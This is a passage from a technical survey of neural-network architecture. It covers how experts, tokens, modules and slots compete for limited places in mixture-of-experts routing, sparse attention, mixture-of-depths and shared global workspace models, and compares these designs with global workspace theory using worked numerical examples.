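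Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, studied a small language model with 1,024 experts in each of its eight layers. Each expert was a single neuron whose output always lay along one line, so they could list the ten words that each of the 8,192 experts promoted most. About 15 per cent of the experts had a clear theme. One promoted "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another promoted "London", "Paris", "Berlin" and "Rome". Another 8 per cent turned one kind of content into another, such as a verb stem into a suffix, and 12 per cent handled very frequent tokens and fragments left by splitting text into tokens. The remaining 65 per cent were moderately mixed.

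Ternovtsii and Bilak also intervened in the model, because a list of words does not prove that an expert does what its label suggests. When they stopped the router from selecting one expert labelled "geographic", the probability of geographic words fell by 23 per cent on suitable prompts. Blocking a temporal expert reduced the probability of temporal words by 34 per cent, while blocking a randomly chosen expert had no effect. Rewriting a geographic expert's output reduced the probability of geographic words by 46 per cent on relevant prompts and did not change it on others.

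Blocking two other experts, one labelled for numbers and the other for connecting words such as "moreover", made almost no difference because the router rarely selected them for the test prompts. The experiments are good evidence that some experts have identifiable functions. They are weaker evidence about large models, whose experts contain thousands of neurons and can combine many functions.

The selection also depends on context. For the word "bank", the experts chosen in "muddy river bank" and those chosen in "The central bank" overlapped by only 14 per cent at first. The few experts common to both phrases mostly handled grammar. This is a single example, but a fixed assignment by word, like the one in DeepSeek-V4's first layers, would give "bank" the same experts in both phrases.

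*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* reviews mixed evidence on how specialised individual experts are. Specialisation seems to appear early in training, and switching off individual experts can reliably change a model's behaviour. But many abilities depend on combinations of many experts across layers, and one group of researchers claims that sparse selection spreads knowledge more widely than an ordinary network does. These findings are compatible if experts perform small operations and a piece of knowledge needs several of those operations.

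### How much the choice of expert matters

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, by Ternovtsii and Bilak, tested whether a good router makes a model much better, as it should if experts have distinct functions. The models had 76 to 84 million parameters, again with single-neuron experts, and were trained on WikiText-103. Ternovtsii and Bilak first compared five versions of a router that scores experts by the angle between two vectors. Some versions selected twelve experts at once, and others selected a few at a time and rescored the experts after each round. Perplexity stayed between 33.93 and 34.72 over 15 training runs, so the route a token took through the experts made little difference to it.

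They then removed learning from the router. With random, untrained expert vectors, perplexity was 35.03, and with a fixed assignment that ignored content, it was 36.04. A learned router that selected only one expert did no better, at 36.14. A standard dot-product router reached 32.76, but it had about five times as many parameters as the angle-based router. Enlarging the angle-based router to match lowered its perplexity to 33.14. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

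Ternovtsii and Bilak emphasise how small the differences are, but these differences look larger beside their result for an ordinary feed-forward network, which had no routing and did the same amount of computation per token. That network had a perplexity of 34.49. The standard router lowered this by 1.73, whereas random and fixed routing both raised it. In these models, then, all the benefit of having many experts depended on choosing among them sensibly, although several ways of choosing worked about equally well. Whether this holds for models thousands of times larger is unknown.

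Different routers give similar results partly because training fits the experts to whatever tokens they receive. Even random expert vectors tend to send similar tokens to the same expert, which can then specialise in them. The competition for tokens therefore shapes an expert's role as much as the role affects which tokens the expert wins. Two training runs from different starting points produced experts with unrelated parameters but partly similar functions. The most closely matched experts shared far more of their top twenty words than chance would predict.

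### Whether routers share a structure

Each layer has its own experts and a router with its own parameters, so expert 5 in one layer has no particular connection with expert 5 in the next. But all the routers read the same residual stream, which changes gradually as layers add to it. In *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026) asked whether the competitions among experts for one token follow a common pattern across layers.

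They first separated the part of each token's vector that can affect a router's ranking from the part that can't. With eight experts, a router's ranking depends on at most seven independent directions in the vector, because raising all eight scores by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. They then rotated each layer's coordinates to line up these parts as closely as possible, and looked for a single linear rule that would predict the next layer's state from the current one.

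In four models with 16 to 64 experts per layer, the rule explained 39 to 71 per cent of the variation in the next state. It retained 79 to 90 per cent of the predictive power of separate rules for each pair of neighbouring layers. A single rule worked poorly without the rotation. The improvement from the rotation almost disappeared when Labzin and colleagues mismatched the tokens between layers before aligning them, so it did not come merely from the method's flexibility.

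The pattern may partly reflect the slow change of the residual stream. The stream's main directions of variation were even easier to predict from layer to layer than the part of the stream that the routers use. But they identified only between 41 and 80 per cent of the winning experts, compared with about 99 per cent or more for the routers' part. A token's successive contests are therefore related, and so is the information that decides them. But each router makes its own selection, and the result of one contest can affect the next only through what the winners add to the stream.

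### What the experts win

In a mixture-of-experts layer, as in global workspace theory, the competitors are processors, but they compete to process a single token. The token is already in the network, and the competition decides only which experts process it. The selected experts add their results to that token's residual stream. The other experts in the layer don't receive these results, although later layers can read the stream.

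There are also many contests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, of which 58 choose experts by score, so each token goes through 58 contests with six winners each. A text of 1,000 tokens involves 58,000 contests. Kimi K3 has 92 mixture-of-experts layers with 16 winners in each, or 1,472 wins per token. The contests for different tokens in a layer can take place at the same time, and one expert can win many of them while its rivals win others. There is no common place for which all the experts in the model compete, and Wu and colleagues themselves write that a mixture-of-experts model has no component similar to a global workspace.

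## Tokens competing for limited places

In some designs, tokens compete too, not only experts. They compete for places in an expert, for a later token's attention or for entry to a whole layer. Because tokens carry content, this resembles the competition in global workspace theory more closely than competition between experts does.

### Places in an expert

Some hardware needs to know in advance how many tokens an expert will process. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, therefore gave every expert a fixed number of places:

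capacity = (tokens in the batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

With 64 tokens, 8 experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert has 8 × 1.25 = 10 places. If the router sends 14 tokens to one expert, the expert drops 4 of them, even though at least 20 of the 80 places across all experts stay empty. A dropped token skips the expert, and the residual stream carries it unchanged to the next layer.

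The published pseudocode for the Switch Transformer numbers each expert's tokens in batch order and keeps the first ones that fit. If the router sends 14 tokens to an expert with room for 10, the expert drops the last 4, even if their router scores were higher than those of the first 10.

*Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) fills places by score instead of in queue order. Its method, Batch Prioritized Routing, first sorts all the tokens in a batch of images by their highest routing weight, so the lowest-scoring tokens miss out when places run short. Tokens from one image can therefore take places from tokens in another image in the same batch. According to *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023), this improves performance significantly, especially when each token goes to a single expert.

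One remedy for dropping is to send the surplus tokens to experts with free places. Fedus and Zoph's team tried this and found no benefit. They suspected that a token does worse with an expert that has not learned to handle it. *CIPHER-MoE* (2026) found that rerouting did worse than dropping in models with more than 250 billion parameters trained on specialised material. It attributes this to rerouted tokens changing the mix of tokens on which the receiving experts specialise. Under strict dropping, each expert trains only on the highest-scoring tokens that fit within its limit.

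How many tokens lose their places depends on how well the router balances the load. Fedus and colleagues typically saw fewer than 1 per cent of tokens dropped. Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing*, measured over-capacity ratios of 20 to 40 per cent for some experts. Other developers have removed the limit. Megatron Core, Nvidia's software for training large models, processes every routed token by default, as *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains. The developers of the language model Mellum2 also chose to drop no tokens, although *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found no meaningful difference in quality between capacity factors of 1.0 and 1.5 in short runs.

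The expert updates each token that wins a place, but winning doesn't allow any additional tokens to attend to it. At the next attention step, later tokens can attend to both the selected and the dropped tokens.

### Expert-choice routing

Zhou and colleagues reversed the direction of the selection. Their router still scores every pairing of a token with an expert, but each expert then takes the k tokens that score highest for it. They set

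k = nc/e

where n is the number of tokens, e is the number of experts and c is the average number of experts per token. With 64 tokens, 8 experts and c = 2, each expert takes 16 tokens.

Suppose there are three tokens and three experts, and c is 1, so each expert takes one token. The table shows each token's softmax weights, with the selections in bold.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
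| Token 1 | **0.50** | **0.45** | 0.05 |
| Token 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Token 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | **0.70** |

Experts A and B both take token 1, expert C takes token 3, and no expert takes token 2. If each token went to its best expert instead, tokens 1 and 2 would both go to A, and B would get no tokens.

Every expert gets the same number of tokens, so the model needs no balancing penalty. The model matched the perplexity of ordinary top-2 routing in fewer than half the training steps. In a version with 64 experts, most tokens went to one or two experts, 23 per cent went to three or four, and about 3 per cent went to more than four. When Zhou and colleagues capped each token at two experts, average accuracy on eleven language tasks fell from 84.0 to 83.2 per cent, but a cap of three made no difference. Giving some tokens more processing than others therefore seems to help, though only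 slightly.

Expert choice has a drawback when a model writes text, because whether token 5 wins a place depends on the scores of tokens 6, 7 and 8, which don't exist yet. During training they do exist, so the selection leaks information about later tokens, as *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) points out. If token 5 loses, some later token may have scored higher. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* gives this as the reason most language models still choose experts for each token separately, even though that may not be the best method in other respects. Diffusion language models avoid the problem because they revise many positions together, and *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies expert choice to them.

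Like a dropped token, a token that no expert selects misses the layer's processing, but its vector stays in the residual stream, where attention can read it.

### Top-k sparse attention

In ordinary attention, each token can attend to every earlier token, while sparse attention limits the number. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), each token attends to 2,048 earlier tokens, which is 1.6 per cent of a 128,000-token text.

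A small scoring network called the lightning indexer makes the selection before attention begins. The score of an earlier token is

score = Σⱼ wⱼ ReLU(qⱼ · k)

where the vectors qⱼ and the weights wⱼ come from the token that is doing the reading, k is a vector from the earlier token, and the sum runs over several heads, or parallel scorers. Suppose there are two heads, with q₁ = (1, 0), q₂ = (0, 1), w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5. An earlier token with the vector (2, 1) scores 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. One with (1.5, −1) scores 1.5 + 0 = 1.5, and one with (−3, 2) scores 0 + 1 = 1. If only two can win, the third loses. The ReLU prevents its poor match on the first head from cancelling its good match on the second, which would have given it a score of −2. The model then runs ordinary softmax attention over the winners.

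DeepSeek trained the indexer to predict where full attention would put its weight. For the first 1,000 steps, the model still used full attention, so the indexer could learn from every earlier token. After that, attention was sparse and the indexer learned only from the tokens it had selected, so it received no direct correction when it overlooked an important one. It never received a gradient from the model's errors in predicting text, so a high score means that a token resembles those to which full attention gave a large weight.

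Tokens compete separately for each query. When the model moves on to the next token, the indexer scores all the earlier tokens again, and *IndexCache* (2026) describes how every layer does so independently. Selection makes a token available only to that query in that layer. Tokens that are not selected stay in memory, where the next query or the next layer may select them.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes a compressed version that merges every four tokens into one entry, then selects 512 entries per query in the Flash model and 1,024 in the Pro model. In a million-token text, 512 entries are about 0.2 per cent of all entries. But each query also reads the 128 most recent tokens, whatever their scores, and other layers read the whole text in a coarser form, with 128 tokens merged into each entry. In the Flash model, 21 layers select entries and 20 read the coarse version, according to *Language Models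 Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). Later tokens can therefore still read a coarse version of text whose entries are never selected.

DeepSeek-V4 also has a form of null option. The softmax applied to the selected entries has an extra learned term in its denominator, so a query can give almost no weight to any of them. The indexer still fills all 512 places, because the null option applies only after selection.

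*Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports that neighbouring layers select strongly overlapping sets of tokens in this kind of attention. The GLM-5 models from the Chinese company Z.ai also use it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) exploits this overlap by letting some layers reuse an earlier layer's selection. In the second half of that network, the first layer to make a full selection also picks a larger pool of candidates, for example 2,048 blocks of eight positions (16,384 positions in all). Later layers that make a new selection must choose their 512 from this pool.

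A position that loses one contest can now be excluded from several later ones, which brings the design closer to a common selection. But each pool serves only one query, and the next token gets a new pool. DeepSeek's engineers also say that sharing one selection across the whole network limited performance in earlier designs. Different layers apparently need to read different parts of a text.

### Mixture-of-depths

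Expert places determine which tokens a layer processes, and sparse attention determines which tokens a query can read. *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) combines the two. A router gives each token one score, and only the k highest-scoring tokens enter a block, which consists of an attention step and a feed-forward step. The block multiplies its result for each selected token by the router's score and adds it to that token's residual stream. The other tokens' vectors do not change.

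The best version admitted 256 of 2,048 tokens, an eighth of the total, to every second block. The blocks in between processed all the tokens. Attention in a restricted block therefore compares about one sixty-fourth as many pairs of tokens as in a full block.

Suppose the text is "The trophy did not fit because it was", and "trophy", "fit" and "it" win places in the restricted block. In that block, "it" can attend to "trophy", "fit" and itself, but not to "because". The final token, "was", can't attend to anything there, and no token can attend to it. The next block admits every token, so "was" can attend to the whole text again, including the other tokens that lost.

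Raposo and colleagues trained models with 60 million to 3 billion parameters. With the same training computation, the best versions improved on ordinary transformers by up to 1.5 per cent on the training objective. One model with 220 million parameters did slightly better than an ordinary model of the same size and completed each training step more than 60 per cent faster. When the researchers admitted tokens at random, the models performed drastically worse, so the benefit depends on which tokens are admitted.

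The router sent some tokens through nearly every restricted block and others through as few as possible. In a preliminary analysis, the tokens that entered more blocks tended to be those where the model's prediction of the next token was less certain. This resembles selection by importance, which is closer to global workspace theory than the even spread of work that developers want across experts. But routing also has to account for later tokens, because they cannot attend to a token in a block that it skipped.

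As in expert choice, selection depends on tokens that don't exist yet when the model is generating text. Raposo and colleagues solved this by training a small predictor to predict from each token alone whether it would be among the top k. The predictor was soon more than 97 per cent accurate, and using it made little difference to performance. Tokens therefore no longer compete directly during generation. Each is selected or rejected on its own, so the number selected can vary.

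Researchers have since developed related ways to give tokens different amounts of processing. Mixture-of-Recursions reuses the same layers several times, and each level of depth selects the tokens it processes, according to Envisioning's glossary entry *expert choice routing*. Another approach adds experts that do nothing. Raposo and colleagues had already tried this, and it worked distinctly better than giving ordinary experts fewer places and letting the surplus tokens skip the layer. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* lists such experts as an important direction for varying the computation per token.

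*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* also lets tokens skip much of the network, but it selects them by position instead of having them compete. Most tokens in a prompt pass through only the first 20 of the model's 40 layers, while those in the last stretch of the prompt pass through all 40. Tokens in the upper layers can still attend to the ones that stopped halfway, because the network computes the keys and values for those layers from the output of layer 20. Raposo and colleagues had suggested a similar separation, in which other tokens could attend to a token that did not itself attend to any.

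### Many winners and a closed circle of readers

Of all these designs, mixture-of-depths comes closest to global workspace theory. The competitors are contents, all the tokens in a text compete for the same places, and the tokens that lose are temporarily unavailable to the rest. These similarities leave open whether the competition produces a single common winner.

Each restricted block holds a new contest with 256 winners. A token that wins repeatedly comes closer to being lasting common content, but it always shares the block with other winners. Only the token itself and winners later in the text can attend to it at that block. The losers receive nothing there, whereas in global workspace theory the losing processors also receive the winning content.

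In an ordinary block, every attention head and every neuron in the feed-forward step can work on all the tokens. When tokens compete for places, this machinery can work only on the winners, so winning gives a token no more access than it would have had without a contest. This counts against the possible reply that the machinery inside the block is the relevant audience.

Limiting how many tokens a layer admits isn't enough to make it a workspace. If k were reduced to 1, there would be a single winner, but that token could attend only to itself. No other token could attend to it until the next block, where it would have no priority over the tokens that weren't selected.

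Raposo and colleagues suggest an extension in which a router could send especially useful tokens to a long-term memory that later attention steps could consult. A token would compete once, when it entered the memory, and winning would make it available to later steps that otherwise could not have attended to it.

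## Modules competing to write to a shared workspace

The long-term memory that Raposo and colleagues suggested resembles the shared workspace, a design that already existed for modular networks. The shared workspace developed from an earlier network that had a similar competition but no shared memory.

### Recurrent independent mechanisms

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a state vector from each step to the next. Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, divided such a network into modules, each with its own state and parameters, and let only k of them update at each step. They reasoned that the world consists largely of processes that run separately and interact only occasionally, as when two balls collide, so a network with the same structure should cope better when only some of those processes change.

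The modules compete for access to the current input. Each one forms a query from its own state and compares it with a key from each element of the input. The input also contains a null option, an extra element of all zeros. A softmax turns each module's scores into weights, and the network activates the k modules that give the null option the least weight.

The null option consists of zeros, so its key does too, and its score is 0 for every module. If the input has one other element and a module gives that element a score of s, the module's weight on the null option is 1/(1 + e^s). Four modules with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 would put weights of 0.12, 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73 on the null option, so with k = 2 the first two would become active. If the input were a hundred times weaker, all four weights would be close to 0.50, but the same two modules would be selected. The null option can't fill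 any of the k places, so exactly k modules update at every step, however weak the input is.

The null option's value is also zero, so a winning module that gives it half the weight receives the input at half strength.

Each active module then attends to the states of all the modules, including the inactive ones, which may hold useful information from earlier steps. The inactive modules keep their old states and receive nothing at that step. This is the opposite of a broadcast, in which the winners of the competition send information to the rest.

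Goyal and Lamb's team tested the network on a copying task, in which it had to reproduce ten digits after a long run of blank inputs. After training with 50 blank steps, networks with six modules, of which two, three or four were active, made no measurable error with 200 blank steps. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network, had an error of 3.56 or 4.32 depending on its size, and a transformer had an error of 0.54. The modular networks probably did better because a module can stay inactive during the blank steps and so avoid overwriting what it has stored.

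With nine modules, the error on the longer sequences depended on how many were active. It was 0.00 with three, four or five active, 0.15 with two and 0.24 with all nine. Communication between modules mattered more, since the error ranged from 0.56 to 5.0 when they competed for the input but could not attend to each other. Unlike in a mixture-of-experts layer, selecting modules doesn't save computation, because the program calculates an update for every module and then discards the inactive modules' updates.

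*Learning to Combine Top-Down and Bottom-Up Signals in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) arranges such modules in layers and uses the same rule to activate the modules for which the null option is least relevant. Only the active modules query the other modules in their layer.

### Writing to the slots and reading from them

Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, replaced direct communication between modules with a shared workspace made up of a few slots, each of which is a vector. At every stage, the modules compete to write to the slots, and then all the modules read the updated workspace. A stage is one time step in a recurrent network and one layer in a transformer. In an ordinary transformer, the token positions serve as the modules.

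Let M be a matrix with one row for each slot and R a matrix with one row for each module's state. The slots supply the queries, and the modules supply the keys and values:

Q = MW₁, K = RW₂, V = RW₃

The matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃ contain learned numbers. The proposed new contents of the slots are

C = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key, and dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing with that length. The softmax gives each slot its own set of weights over the modules. This is the soft version. In the hard version, only the k highest-scoring modules write. Because the queries come from the slots, what a slot already holds affects what it takes in next.

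A gate then combines the new contents with the old:

M ← I × tanh(C) + F × M

The multiplication works entry by entry, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. I is the input gate, which controls how much new content enters. F is the forget gate, which controls how much old content stays. The network calculates both with the sigmoid function s:

I = s(GW₄), F = s(GW₅), G = A + tanh(M)

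Here M is the old contents and A is the average of the inputs to all the modules, after a learned matrix and a ReLU transform each one. Since this average includes the losing modules, they can slightly affect how much old content a slot keeps or how much new content it admits, but they can't add content of their own.

In the last step, module i forms a query from its state hᵢ and compares it with a key from each slot. A softmax over the slots gives the weights aᵢⱼ, and the module adds the weighted slot values vⱼ to its state:

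hᵢ ← hᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

This step has no top-k selection, so the modules that lost the competition to write also read the slots. In recurrent independent mechanisms, by contrast, only the winners received anything from the other modules. After reading the slots, each module carries out its own update, which is a recurrent step or, in a transformer, a feed-forward layer.

### An example with one slot

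Suppose that three modules compete for one slot, that their scores are 2, 1 and 0, and that each wants to write a single number: 4, −2 and 10. Softmax gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Soft competition therefore writes

0.665 × 4 + 0.245 × (−2) + 0.090 × 10 = 3.07

Top-1 selection writes 4, the value from the highest-scoring module. Top-2 selection gives weights of 0.731 and 0.269 and writes 2.39.

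Under soft competition, a module with a low weight can still have a large influence if its value is large. If the third module's value changes from 10 to 40, soft competition writes 5.77, while the other two results stay at 4 and 2.39. The third module still has only 9 per cent of the weight, but it now contributes 3.60 to the total, more than the 2.66 from the module with the highest score.

Even when only one module writes to a slot, the gate can leave a mixture of old and new contents there. Suppose the three values are 0.4, −0.2 and 1.0, chosen to keep the numbers in a range where tanh doesn't flatten them. The proposed update is then 0.307 under soft competition and 0.4 under top-1 selection. If the slot already holds 0.6, the input gate is 0.8 and the forget gate is 0.5, the slot ends up with 0.54 under soft competition and 0.60 under top-1 selection. The old contents contribute 0.30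 in both cases.

All three modules then read the slot. With a single slot, each module's softmax has only one score, so the weight is always 1 and every module adds the same vector to its state. With two slots, every module can still read the whole workspace, but each can receive a different mixture of the slots' values. Suppose the values are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A module that scores the slots 2 and 0 gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12 and receives (0.88, 0.12), while one that scores them 0 and 2 receives (0.12, 0.88).

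### The number of writers and the number of slots

With several slots, "the top k modules write" could mean that each slot chooses its own k writers or that one set of k modules writes to all the slots. Goyal and Didolkar's team gives pseudocode for two modular networks, and both choose a single set before any slot attends. The recurrent network picks the modules that best match the current input, and these write the information they have just read from that input. The transformer version divides each position's vector among several modules and scores each module from its own part of the vector.

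The winners and the old contents of the workspace then compete on the same terms for each slot's soft attention. A slot can therefore give most of its weight to the old contents and take in little from the winners.

For an ordinary transformer, Goyal and colleagues specify only that the k modules with the highest scores write to the workspace. Each module has a separate score for every slot, so this doesn't settle whether all slots share the same k writers or each slot has its own. Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026), in *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, rebuilt this version and selected writers separately for each of eight slots, with a limit of 20 per cent of the tokens.

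Whether the slots select the same patches or different ones can determine whether any patches are excluded. One of the tasks that Willems and colleagues used has 225 image patches, so each slot can accept 45. The eight slots have 360 places in total, so every patch could write to at least one slot if the slots select different patches. If the same 45 patches wrote to all the slots, the other 180 would have no influence.

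The number of writers limits how many modules can contribute to the workspace, and the number of slots limits how many separate vectors it can hold. With one slot and soft competition, every module writes to the same vector. With eight slots and one writer, the workspace holds eight vectors, but all their new content comes from one module. Global workspace theory allows several processes to win together as a coalition, so one slot with several writers fits the theory fairly well. Eight slots with different contents are harder to reconcile with a bottleneck that admits one representation at a time.

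The slots also reduce the computation needed for communication. If 225 patches attend to each other directly, the network has to compare 50,625 pairs. With eight slots, it needs 1,800 comparisons for writing and another 1,800 for reading. With a fixed number of slots, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of modules rather than to its square.

A network that predicts text needs a further change, because a workspace shared by all positions would give earlier positions information about later words. Goyal and colleagues therefore keep a separate workspace for each position. In their language model, the modules at each position compete for that position's two slots. A text of 1,000 tokens then has 1,000 workspaces, with no workspace shared across the whole text.

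### Soft and hard competition in the experiments

The clearest comparison of soft and hard writing comes from CATER, a set of videos in which objects move around a grid of 36 cells and sometimes cover each other. The network must predict which cell contains a particular object at the end of the video. Preprocessing reduces each video to a sequence of ten positions, and the workspace has eight slots. In the hard version, only five of the ten positions can write to the workspace.

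With one guess, the soft version chose the right cell in 71.33 per cent of cases, the hard version in 71.07 per cent and an ordinary transformer in 70.83 per cent. The soft version's score varied by 0.34 points between runs and the transformer's by 0.44, so these results don't establish a ranking. With five guesses, the hard version did slightly better than the soft one, at 88.6 per cent against 88.3. A Set Transformer, which also passes information through a few vectors but doesn't keep them from one layer to the next, reached only 65.3 per cent with one guess.

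On this task, the hard version, which excludes the losers completely, did about as well as the soft one. Any benefit from the workspace therefore probably comes from what the two versions share, a set of persistent slots that every position reads, rather than from excluding the losers.

But this was a weak test of exclusion, because half of the positions could write and the workspace had eight slots for ten positions. The soft version may also have learned to give the less useful positions so little weight that removing them made no difference. In the language-modelling experiment on WikiText-103, where two of four modules could write, hard competition gave the lowest perplexity, ahead of soft competition and the same network without a workspace.

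### Results with different numbers of slots

In a second set of experiments, Goyal and colleagues added the workspace to SCOFF, an earlier modular network, and varied the number of slots. The task was to predict the paths of bouncing balls. The segregation score measures how well the network separates the balls in its internal representation. It is 1 for perfect separation and about 0 for random separation.

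| Communication between modules | Segregation score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, no workspace | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 slots | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 slots | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 slots | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 slots | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 slots | 0.351 | 0.080 |

They interpret the poor result with ten slots as support for a workspace of limited capacity, but two slots did worse than no workspace at all, which complicates this interpretation. Five to eight slots worked best, and the bouncing-ball scenes in their experiments contain three to eight balls, so the best number may depend on how many things the network has to track. The limit would then be a property of the task, whereas in global workspace theory it is a property of the workspace and stays small even when a person has many things to track.

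### What else the workspace improved

In another task, each image showed three clusters of points and the network had to decide whether they formed an equilateral triangle. Only the few patches that contain points matter, so a network that lets only a few patches write to its slots should do well. Goyal and colleagues found that transformers with a workspace learned faster and became more accurate than those without one.

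*Associative Transformer* (Sun, Ochiai and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison and got the opposite result. The workspace network reached 91.66 per cent, and a small vision transformer reached 99.47. Size doesn't explain the gap. The transformer had almost seven times as many parameters, but a workspace network enlarged to 16.6 million, slightly more than the transformer, reached only 81.78 per cent. The two teams used different training schedules, so it is hard to say which comparison is fairer.

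The evidence is more consistent for Sort-of-CLEVR, a set of simple scenes with questions such as which shape is closest to the red object. Goyal and colleagues again found faster learning and higher accuracy with a workspace. On questions about relations between objects, Sun and colleagues measured 73.43 per cent accuracy with a workspace and at most 63.35 per cent with a vision transformer. Willems and colleagues measured 94.7 per cent overall with a workspace and 93.7 per cent without one. The gap was larger on questions involving three objects, at 85.4 against 82.9 per cent. All three teams found an advantage, but its size depends heavily on how well the ordinary transformer performs.

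Goyal and Didolkar's team used the same task to test which parts of the design matter. Emptying the slots at every layer made learning much slower, so keeping their contents between layers helps. The team also replaced the slots with two rounds of direct attention per layer, which, like a workspace, lets information from more than two positions combine. That network did considerably worse, so the extra round of communication can't account for the workspace's benefit.

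The workspace also helped when a network moved from one Atari video game to another. The researchers trained ten-module networks on one of three games and then on one of twelve others, for a total of 36 pairs. Adding a workspace to recurrent independent mechanisms raised the median score by a factor of 1.13 on the first game and 1.11 on the second. They suggest that the modules divided knowledge more sensibly, so skills carried over and new learning disturbed less of the old, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

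A network that generated rows of handwritten digits pixel by pixel provides more direct evidence of a division of labour. Without a workspace, one of its four modules was active for every pixel. With a workspace of two slots, one module handled pixels near the middle of each digit, another handled the gaps between digits, and a third handled the areas above and below them. The error also fell from 0.000050 to 0.000042.

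### Slots for thousands of candidates

The Associative Transformer, which Sun and colleagues proposed as an improvement on the shared workspace, has far more slots and competitors. It pools the tokens from a whole batch of images, so patches from different images compete with each other. In the largest case, which has 128 slots, about 32,800 tokens compete for 512 places, so about 1.6 per cent of them can be selected. An additional penalty encourages the network to select a varied set of tokens.

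The top-k cutoff matters a great deal in this design. The small version averaged 79.70 per cent accuracy on three image tasks. When Sun and colleagues replaced the top-k step with dense attention, accuracy fell to 73.75 per cent, which is lower than the 77.40 per cent they obtained by removing the whole workspace layer. Exclusion is probably so much more valuable here than in CATER because the soft version mixes in tens of thousands of tokens, most of them from other images, whereas in CATER it mixed in only five extra positions.

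But the slots no longer function as a workspace, because the competition determines what the network stores in the long run and has no effect on what is available at the moment. During training, each batch changes the slots only slightly, with 90 per cent of the weight on the old contents and 10 per cent on the new. After training, Sun and colleagues freeze them, so a new image can't write anything. The slots hold general patterns from the training images, and a new image's tokens move towards the patterns they most resemble.

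### Changes to the competition

Other researchers have changed what writes to the workspace. *Stateful active facilitator* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) uses a shared store to train teams of software agents that have to cooperate, for example to pick up treasure that one agent can't lift alone. All the agents send signals to the store, which filters them and passes the result to a critic, a network that judges the agents' actions during training. The store's contents therefore guide what the agents learn, but the agents never read them while acting and work without the store after training.

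In *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace* (2025), three modules share a workspace with a single state. One handles images, another handles digits, and the third, the incrementer, performs an operation on the workspace's contents. The modules compete for turns as well as space, and learned gates control which module's output enters at each step. This lets the network solve an arithmetic problem by using the modules in the right order.

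*An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture* (Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues, 2026) also uses a single workspace vector, but with soft competition between sources such as text and images. The network first mixes all the sources equally. It then forms a query from this mixture, compares the query with a key from each source, and uses the resulting softmax weights to mix the sources again.

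They trained this selector to handle corrupted inputs while the rest of the network stayed fixed. On a set of simple shapes, it used 4,544 trained parameters, compared with 92,578 and 113,340 for two other methods, and did better than both at most corruption levels absent from its training. It tended to give less weight to more corrupted sources, with a correlation of −0.64 for the shapes and −0.29 for film posters and plot summaries.

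SyncNet, the network that Willems and colleagues built, has no contest for places at all. Each module has a content vector and a phase, which is a direction that changes over time. All the modules send messages through one shared channel, and module i receives

rᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ mⱼ (zⱼ · zᵢ)

where mⱼ is the message from module j, zⱼ and zᵢ are the two phases, each a vector of length 1, and the sum runs over the N other modules. A message of 4 counts as 4 before averaging if the two phases point the same way, as 0 if they are at right angles, and as −4 if they are opposite. Every message enters the channel, and the receiver's phase determines how much of it gets through.

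The number of dimensions in a phase limits how many messages a module can keep separate, much as the number of slots limits a workspace. SyncNet's accuracy on Sort-of-CLEVR was 73.5 per cent with two dimensions and 90.0 per cent with three, and it hardly rose after that. Its best accuracy was 91.9 per cent, compared with 94.7 per cent for the workspace with top-k writing.

SyncNet did better on SQOOP, a test of whether a network can apply what it has learned to new combinations of objects. In the hardest version, each object appears with only one partner during training. SyncNet answered 72.9 per cent of the questions about new pairs correctly, 5.1 percentage points more than any other design in the comparison, which included the shared workspace. But a version that replaced the phases with ordinary soft attention between modules reached 72.5 per cent. Willems and colleagues conclude that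 the stable division into modules matters more than the method that connects them. The experiment also shows that a modular network can do well on this test without excluding any module from communication.

Recent work has revived explicit workspaces with language models in mind. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes the Global Key-Value Workspace, which was added to pretrained language models. In the network in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026), four modules and a null option, whose message is zero, compete through a softmax, and every module receives the same resulting message.

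## Slots competing for inputs

In a shared workspace, modules compete to write to the slots. Researchers also use "slot competition" for the reverse arrangement, in which the slots compete to explain parts of the input. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced the best-known version in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. They wanted a network that gives each object in a picture its own vector, without anyone marking the objects in the training images.

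### One round of Slot Attention

A convolutional network, which analyses an image area by area, first turns the image into a grid of input vectors. Slot Attention then divides these inputs among a few slots. Each slot starts as a random vector drawn from the same learned distribution. The slots also share their parameters, unlike the experts in a mixture-of-experts layer, so any slot can come to represent any object.

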